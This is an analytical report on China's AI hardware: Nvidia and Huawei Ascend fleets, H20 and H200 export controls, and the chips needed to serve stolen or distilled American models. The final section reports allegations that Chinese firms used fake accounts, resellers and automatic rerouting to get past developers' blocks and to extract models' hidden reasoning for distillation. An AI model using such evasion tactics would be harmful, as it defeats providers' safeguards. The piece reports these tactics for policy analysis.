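Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascends in inference and eight to ten in training. A company with both kinds of chip can therefore get more out of them by training on Nvidia's and serving customers on Huawei's. China's largest AI developers moved toward this division in 2026, though none is known to have completed it.

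### DeepSeek's two fleets

Most public information about DeepSeek's hardware comes from the leaked record of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors. According to that record, as reported by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips (the H100 and its relatives), most of them delivered in the previous two months. That total may include the 16,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei allocated to DeepSeek. Epoch AI counts each 950 as about half an H100, so the Ascends would then account for about 8,000 of the 20,000.

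Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the record. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of his remarks. This suggests the leak was genuine but doesn't confirm the figures.

DeepSeek has used Ascends mainly for inference, and Liang reportedly told the investors that it relied on Nvidia chips to develop its models. Cunningham thinks Moonshot, too, still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. As recently as September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's tokens. By December 2026, DeepSeek was publishing production figures for the 950DT. It hasn't said what share of its traffic runs on Ascends, and its serving program still supports Nvidia chips.

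Some of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips may be illegal imports. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips to develop an upcoming model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). In the leaked record, Liang says larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. This is consistent with The Information's report, but Liang doesn't say which chips or how many. He also says DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, so efficiency isn't its only motive.

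### ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

ByteDance gets much of its Nvidia capacity abroad. In March 2026 it was planning to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, according to press reports summarized in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion and support research outside China and customers worldwide. ByteDance was already the main tenant of a Malaysian data center that opened in October 2022, the month of the first broad US chip controls.

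Within China, ByteDance is buying more domestic chips. It raised its 2026 capital spending by at least 25% and gave Chinese chips a larger share of the budget to reduce geopolitical risk and follow Beijing's wishes, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). In June it was negotiating with Iluvatar CoreX, which would become its third large Chinese supplier after Huawei and Cambricon (*ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu*, ServerNews, 2026). The planned purchase is for at least 50,000 inference chips, according to *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026).

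The Malaysian plan shows why ByteDance would rather rent Nvidia chips for training. If a B200 trains about as fast as a GB300, replacing the plan's 36,000 B200s for training would take between 290,000 and 360,000 Ascends. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Replacing the B200s for serving would take fewer than 100,000 Ascends, at the 2.7-to-one ratio in DeepSeek's revenue figures.

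Tencent has signed a five-year lease, worth about $7 billion, with the American company Oracle for about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia, AI钦天监 reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Tencent intends to use the chips to develop models and agents. How Alibaba divides its work is less clear. It now has five data centers in Malaysia and is expanding in Europe and the Middle East, but AI钦天监 cautions against inferring a number of GPUs from cloud sites or assuming that the sites train Alibaba's Qwen models.

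All three companies also ordered Huawei's new chip before DeepSeek released V4, and together they ordered hundreds of thousands, according to Liu in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*. Huawei may not have delivered all the chips. After the release, large companies competed for Huawei's limited output, according to Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*.

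The foreign part of these fleets depends on American policy. Chips for such data centers have needed export licenses since November 2026. If officials refuse the licenses, Chinese developers will mainly lose training capacity, because they can serve customers at home on domestic chips.

### Why dividing the work gains more than sharing it

Suppose a company has 8,000 GB300s and 16,000 Ascends, and needs the capacity of 4,000 GB300s to serve its customers. Four Ascends match one GB300 in serving, and nine match one in training, which is the middle of Cunningham's range. The table shows how much training the company can do while serving all its customers.

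| Arrangement | Use of the Ascends | Use of the GB300s | Training capacity, in GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fleets share both jobs | one third serve, two thirds train | one third serve, two thirds train | about 6,500 |
| Ascends serve, GB300s train | all serve | all train | 8,000 |
| Ascends train, GB300s do the rest | all train | half serve, half train | about 5,800 |

Moving all the serving to Ascends gives the company 23% more training capacity than sharing both jobs, without any new chips. An Ascend that serves customers frees a quarter of a GB300 for training, whereas an Ascend that trains contributes only a ninth of one. The gain for each Ascend that moves from training to serving is therefore

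1/s − 1/t

where s is the number of Ascends that match one GB300 in serving and t is the number that match one in training. Economists call this comparative advantage. The Ascend is worse at both jobs, but less so at serving. If t fell to four, the gain would disappear, and all three arrangements would provide the same training capacity.

The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's older Nvidia chips, although the ratios are smaller. The 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. It should therefore nearly match an H100 in decode but do at most about half as much training.

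The gain may be smaller in practice because the freed Nvidia chips help only if they can work together as a training cluster. A company whose Nvidia servers are scattered among many data centers might have to move them first. Moving the model is much easier. V4-Pro's weights are a little over 800 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 11 minutes. A company can therefore train in Malaysia and serve in China, transferring only the finished weights between the two fleets.

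### Two sets of software

A company that trains a model on Nvidia chips and serves it on Ascends needs two versions of each forward-pass kernel and of the code that moves tokens between experts. DeepSeek's Ascend tools match its Nvidia tools one for one, according to AI钦天监. Before V4's release, DeepSeek spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026)). Training and serving on both kinds of chip would take still more software, because Ascends would also need backward-pass kernels.

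The model's design also has to suit both chips. V4's MXFP4 weights, for example, suit Nvidia's Blackwell and the Ascend 950. A new kind of attention that saves time in training is less useful if it runs slowly on the chips used to serve customers.

The portable kernel language TileLang reduces the duplicate work. According to the leaked record, it lowers performance by only 1% to 2%. Across 16,000 Ascends, a 2% loss is equivalent to losing 320 chips, which is probably worthwhile for a company short of engineers.

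The cost of the software depends little on the size of the fleet, so splitting the work this way suits large companies best. In the example above, the split adds as much training capacity as about 1,500 more GB300s. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for the similar B300, those would cost about $60 million. A company with a tenth as many chips would gain about $6 million worth of capacity but need nearly as many kernels. It would probably have to use software that DeepSeek or Huawei had already written.

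### Plans for larger Ascend fleets

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, ten times its reported allocation, at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. As of September, it intended to use them for inference and had no plans to train on them. The site, in Ulanqab, could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the project (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*).

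Power shouldn't be the limit, because the full site would draw about a gigawatt and 160,000 chips would need about 230 MW if each used as much as a 910C does in a CloudMatrix supernode. The schedule depends more on how many chips Huawei can make. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also want Huawei's chips.

If DeepSeek gets the chips, it could later use some of them for training, which Huawei also intends the 950DT for. Scaling up Cunningham's estimates suggests that 160,000 of the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. This optimistically assumes that they lose no more time to failures and communication than a cluster of 50,000 would.

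DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends. According to TechNode, the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported this on November 3, citing several industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the "core training hardware", which doesn't rule out using Nvidia chips for some of the work.

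The Inner Mongolia site would probably open too late for most of V5's training, so DeepSeek would need a large Ascend cluster elsewhere. Its reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends isn't enough for a model on the scale of Kimi K3. Even if all of them were 950DTs, the final run would take about five months by Cunningham's estimates, and a whole program with five times as much computing would take more than two years. DeepSeek would therefore need many more Ascends, a smaller model or continued use of Nvidia chips. It has already failed once to train a model on Ascends, so the plan is only weak evidence that V5 will be trained on them.

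ByteDance has already pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and more companies may do the same even if Huawei's chips don't catch up in training. Serving customers on Huawei's Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips for training, but only until all the Nvidia chips are being used for training. After that, a company with more Ascends than it needs to serve customers would gain by training on the rest, however inefficiently. A company that lost its Nvidia supply would have to train on Ascends.

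### What this means for a copied model

A company with a copied model has skipped pre-training, where Nvidia's chips have their greatest advantage. It most needs a serving fleet, and Chinese companies are already building theirs from domestic chips. The company in the example could run the copy on its 16,000 Ascends while it continued to train its own model on its GB300s. If it stopped training that model and used the GB300s for serving too, its serving capacity would triple.

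Domestic chips matter even more if the model was stolen. Much of the Nvidia capacity that Chinese companies use is in foreign data centers, where the theft would probably be easier to discover.

But the domestic chips are already serving customers. At the rates DeepSeek published in December, a 950DT earns about $17.60 an hour, so diverting 1,000 of them for a month would lose the company about $13 million in revenue. It would lose much less if it offered the copy to the same customers in place of its own model, and might even earn more if the copy was better. Someone who wanted to use the copy in secret, or for a government, would have to give up the revenue or wait for new chips. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei's main constraint was production capacity. The Chinese developer Zhipu ran out of computing power for a time after demand for its GLM-5 model surged.

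A copied American model might also need more chips than a Chinese one. In the leaked record, Liang says the largest AI models use roughly 800 billion active parameters, while China's most advanced models use tens of billions. American developers rarely publish such figures, so this may be only an informed guess. If he is right, each token would take nearly eight times as much arithmetic as one from Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion. Liang added that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. A copy would give DeepSeek a model it couldn't have trained itself, but the same chips would serve far fewer customers than they would with a smaller model.

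## The Nvidia H20 and the dispute over selling inference chips to China

Chinese companies serve models on domestic chips partly because they can no longer freely buy Nvidia's. Until April 2025 they could buy the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and which is slow at training but can generate tokens faster than the H100. Somala's *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than 1 million H20s in 2024 and notes that most probably went to China. American officials have since restricted the H20, allowed it again and approved sales of the much stronger H200, but Chinese officials have kept most of the approved chips out.

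### How the export limits produced the H20

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed, so slower links were enough to keep Nvidia's H800 legal. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed and set limits on two measures of arithmetic instead. One is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

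The other is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. The rule covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The H20 is a cut-down H100 that performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 2.9, just under 3.2.

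The rule set no limit on memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the US government controlled HBM sold on its own but not HBM already packaged with a chip. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 more and faster memory than the H100:

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
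| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second | 119% |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB a second | 900 GB a second | 100% |

### Why a slower chip can write tokens faster

During decode, most of a chip's arithmetic units are idle while data arrives from memory. Somala estimates that GPUs use about 10% of their rated arithmetic speed when generating tokens and 30% to 50% in training. For an H100, 10% of the 16-bit rating is 99 trillion operations a second, which the H20 can supply, but 30% to 50% is about 300 to 500 trillion, at least twice the H20's maximum.

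The H20's advantage disappears when many users share a chip. By Erdil's formula, with 8-bit weights and short inputs, the H20 reaches its maximum arithmetic speed at 37 users and the H100 at 295. Below 37 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so the H20, which has 19% more bandwidth, is 19% faster. This matches the 20% lead that Somala and the Institute for Progress both give. Above 37 users, the H20's total output stops rising, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44 users.

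KV caches change the result. With 8-bit weights and caches the size of Llama 3 70B's, the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example leaves room on eight chips for hundreds of users with inputs of about 4,000 tokens. The H100s then produce about 1,990 tokens a second per chip, twice the H20s' 990. With inputs of about 128,000 tokens, only 15 users fit on the H20s and 12 on the H100s. The H20s are then 24% faster, producing 81 tokens a second per chip compared with the H100s' 65.

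Smaller caches help the H100 more than the H20. DeepSeek's attention method shrinks the cache by more than 90%, and Somala notes that speed on short and medium inputs then depends less on memory and more on arithmetic. If the example model's caches were a tenth as large, the H100 would outperform the H20 by about 15% even at 128,000 tokens.

The H100 is faster at prefill in every case. Reading 10,000 new tokens takes the example model at least 6.8 seconds on one H20, compared with one second on an H100. The claim that the H20 is 20% faster at inference is therefore true only for decode, and only with few users or large caches.

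### From open sales to a license requirement and back

By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more H20s for over $16 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress calculated that the order would more than double China's stock, and argued that it was probably illegal because a separate rule bars the export of such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". To stay under the rule's size limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers, with fewer than 2,700 in each. The think tank thought Tencent had probably broken the rule already by training its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, though its evidence was indirect. Training on a cluster small enough to be legal would have taken at least four months, but Tencent hasn't said how long it took.

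In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, citing the same supercomputer rule. This stopped the sales without changing the thresholds. Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company couldn't comply by further reducing the capabilities of Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100 and H20.

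The Trump administration reversed course in July and began to license sales. In August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that by late August the government had not published a regulation to implement this, and Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China for the quarter. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to a second Fortune (2025) report published a day later. The problems did not ease, and by late October Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth under the licenses, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). At $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips.

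China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

### The H200: many approvals, few deliveries

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, 141 GB, with a bandwidth of 4.8 TB a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its TPP as 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. The government had required a license for the H20 eight months before Trump's announcement. The case-by-case review policy that took effect in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. The Institute for Progress had proposed adding bandwidth to the controls, but the policy's bandwidth limit of 6.5 TB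 a second is high enough to include both the H20 and the H200.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States on their way to China so the U.S. government could collect its 25% as a tariff.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed the scale of the approvals on November 19, 2026, when it published the license records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had applied to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that officials approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

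U.S. records from December 2025 to May 2026 list more than 879,000 AI chips for China as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them were H200s, they would have about as much total arithmetic speed as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and slightly more memory bandwidth.

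Other evidence shows that deliveries were small. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

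By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside mainland China. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them.

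Chinese officials were willing to make exceptions for training. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Training on Nvidia chips and running inference on Chinese ones is also the best way to use a mixed fleet.

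In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two unnamed sources told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending October 25 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Even at about $12,000 each, the price of the cheaper H20, 600,000 chips would have cost more than $7 billion. Earlier licensed sales can't explain much of the difference, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster, and Kessler had described exports as minimal in July. Nvidia or another seller may still have owned most of the chips, or the sources' figure may be too high.

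Estimates of Nvidia's market share also conflict. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes it as nearly zero before the August deliveries, while IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year. Most of these may have been cheaper cards and chips that arrived through unofficial channels.

On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. The Commerce Department had filed its rule on remote access to chips the day before. That rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations, so Chinese companies will also find it harder to use Nvidia chips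 abroad.

The halt covers both the H20 and the H200, so Nvidia sells neither in China as of December 2026, though Chinese companies can keep using the ones they have. They have also turned to Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is more than twice as many chips as in the H20 order that alarmed the Institute for Progress.

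### The case for a ban

Opponents of H20 sales argued that the government had designed its controls for a time when inference mattered mainly after a model was finished. By 2025, inference had become part of training, through reinforcement learning and the synthetic examples that reasoning models generate to train their successors. Somala adds that a company with more inference capacity can run more automated researchers at once and explore more ideas, so a small early advantage could compound. Inference capacity also determines how many people and companies can use a model and how long it can work on each problem.

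Somala argues for acting quickly because inference chips go out of date slowly. He estimates that arithmetic speed in new GPUs triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold. After four years, a new chip would have nine times the arithmetic speed of an old one but only about 2.6 times the bandwidth. An H20 sold in 2025 would therefore remain useful for decode long after it became too slow for training, and a later ban would not affect chips already delivered.

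Chinese companies are now building separate chip fleets for inference, which supports the earlier claim about it. H20s would also help the holder of a copied model post-train it.

Somala's case is weaker where he suggests that China could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. He bases this on DeepSeek's R1 having about 27 times lower inference costs than OpenAI's o1, but that ratio matches the prices the two companies charged for output, $2.19 and $60 per million tokens. OpenAI's price included its profit margin, so the ratio doesn't measure how much hardware each model needed. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, which American companies could adopt.

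The Institute for Progress also argued that because Nvidia could sell every chip it made, each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American customer. This is a good argument against starting new production, but it doesn't apply to chips Nvidia had already built. Nvidia's write-down suggests that it expected few buyers for those chips elsewhere, although it did sell some of its H20 inventory outside China.

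Supporters of sales replied that Huawei would fill the gap. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei's stockpiled parts to be enough for only about a million Ascend 910Cs and considered Chinese production too small to replace the H20. It underestimated Huawei, which shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025 and should make about 1.5 million in 2026. But demand has grown faster. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if domestic chips met their needs.

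### The case for sales

Supporters of sales assume that Chinese companies will buy accelerators from somebody. If they buy from Nvidia, their programmers write for CUDA, and Huawei's chips remain harder to use. Huawei also loses both revenue it could spend on better chips and customers who would find faults in its software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. When the government relaxed its policy on the H200, Kessler said sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 interview, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's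 exit* (2026).

The argument about revenue is doubtful as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, because an H20 sold in China then adds to the country's capacity without taking a sale from Huawei. This seems to have been the case in 2026, when large companies competed for Huawei's limited output. American sales could still hurt Huawei later, once CXMT makes enough memory for Huawei to produce more chips than its existing customers will buy.

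The argument about CUDA is harder to test. DeepSeek wrote Ascend versions of its main programming tools after the H20 restriction, and CANN supported V4 on the day it was released. But Chinese authorities had begun urging DeepSeek to use Ascends soon after R1's release in January 2025, before the United States restricted the H20, so the restriction can't have started that policy. It may have persuaded more companies that American supplies were unreliable, though earlier US controls had already given them reason to worry.

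Lifting the April 2025 restriction didn't restore the old relationship. The administration offered the H20 and then a chip with nearly seven times the arithmetic speed, but Beijing limited imports of both. Supporters of sales had assumed that Chinese companies would be free to depend on the chips if Washington allowed them. Those companies never got a large, steady supply after the restriction, so it is unclear whether one would have kept them on CUDA.

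Supporters of selling the H20 could argue that it did little to help China build new frontier models, because it is a poor training chip. That argument doesn't apply to the H200, which is at least as good as an H100 for training, the area where Chinese chips are furthest behind. Beijing has been willing to admit some H200s for training while reserving inference for Chinese chips, which suggests that its officials also see training as the greater weakness.

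### Serving a large model on an H20, H200 or Ascend 950DT

The H20 was better at inference than any chip a Chinese company could make in early 2025. Huawei's 950DT has since matched its memory bandwidth and has more than three times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. The table compares their specifications and gives theoretical limits for running the same 100-billion-parameter model. The decode figures assume eight linked chips, and the prefill figures assume one.

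| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 950DT (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, TB a second | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 296 | 1,979 | 1,000 |
| Decode with 4,000-token inputs, tokens a second per chip | 990 | 2,630 | 1,870 |
| Decode with 128,000-token inputs, tokens a second per chip | 81 | 102 | 85 |
| Prefill of 10,000 tokens | 6.8 seconds | 1.0 second | 2.0 seconds |

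On these figures, replacing an H200 in serving takes between one and two 950DTs. The 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would have nearly the same decode throughput per chip but room for fewer users.

Chips running a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro first need enough memory to hold its weights. A standard server with eight H20s falls slightly short at 768 GB, while one with eight H200s has enough at 1,128 GB. Nine 96 GB 950DTs would be enough, or six or seven of the version with more memory. V4's 4-bit format also suits the 950DT better than Hopper chips such as the H20 and H200, which have to expand the weights before calculating.

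The table leaves out one advantage of Nvidia's chips. Someone who stole an American model and its developer's serving code might be able to run them on an H20 or H200 with few changes, if the developer used Nvidia hardware. Running them on the 950DT would require new kernels.

China's existing H20s could therefore be valuable for running a copied model, especially when the inputs are long and the cache is large. One million H20s have a total memory bandwidth of 4 million TB a second, slightly more than the combined bandwidth of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

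## Stolen weights and distilled models on Chinese hardware

A Chinese operator can copy an American model by stealing its weights or by distilling it, and the two methods make very different demands on the operator's chips. Stealing the weights gives the operator the exact model without having to train it. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distilling a model means prompting it for outputs and training another model on them.

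| | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | the original's, as of the day of the theft | part of the original's, mostly in the areas the copier asked about |
| Training | none, unless the holder wants to change the model | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model |
| Design | the original developer's, for American chips | the copier's own, for whatever chips it has |
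| Serving software | new kernels and possibly a whole new serving program | mostly what the copier already uses |

Theft and distillation can also be combined. In the original technical sense, distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal the information this requires. Someone with the weights would have it, and could in principle transfer much of the model's ability to a model designed to suit Chinese chips.

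### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the most detailed official accusation of distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it lowers costs and shortens development. They also say that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of the data it extracted.

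According to the agencies, the companies hid their identity behind resellers, switched routes automatically when an American developer blocked them, and prompted models to write out reasoning that the developers keep hidden. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

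The agencies list the models each company targeted, but some entries conflict with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant a later update, such as V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

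Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published more exact numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that lasted about six weeks, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

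| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies and supports export controls. DeepSeek's number is small, at 150,000 exchanges, and Lambert thinks they would have had a negligible effect on V4. That fits poorly with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy. But Anthropic sees only the traffic to its own models, and it may not have identified all of DeepSeek's exchanges there.

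*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears", according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). None of the six companies responded to The Next Web. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate and widely used, but objects to the fake accounts and to competitors copying its models.

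### How much ability distillation transfers

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a Meta model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
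| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions greatly improved the student's results on easy problems. On hard ones, they raised its score only one to five percentage points above what it achieved with final answers alone. The student seems to have learned to write out its steps, which is enough for school arithmetic, but to have gained little of its teachers' ability to solve hard problems. A frontier developer's student would be hundreds of times larger and could absorb more, but it would also have less to learn. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text, so developers make their models' output less useful to distillers by hiding the reasoning.

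Lambert explains in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, that large developers use distilled text mainly at the start of post-training. It teaches the student model good basic behavior, and is most useful in fields where the student is still weak. Long rounds of reinforcement learning follow, and these contribute more to final performance than they used to. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and some teachers make the student worse. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, and adds that Chinese companies could hire experts in China to write similar data, at a higher cost. Beren's company, Zyphra, distills models too, so both writers know the practice first-hand but have a reason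 to defend it.

The Chinese models' test results suggest that distillation helps developers follow the frontier but not catch up with it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026). CAISI (2026) rated Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. None of these figures separates the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research.

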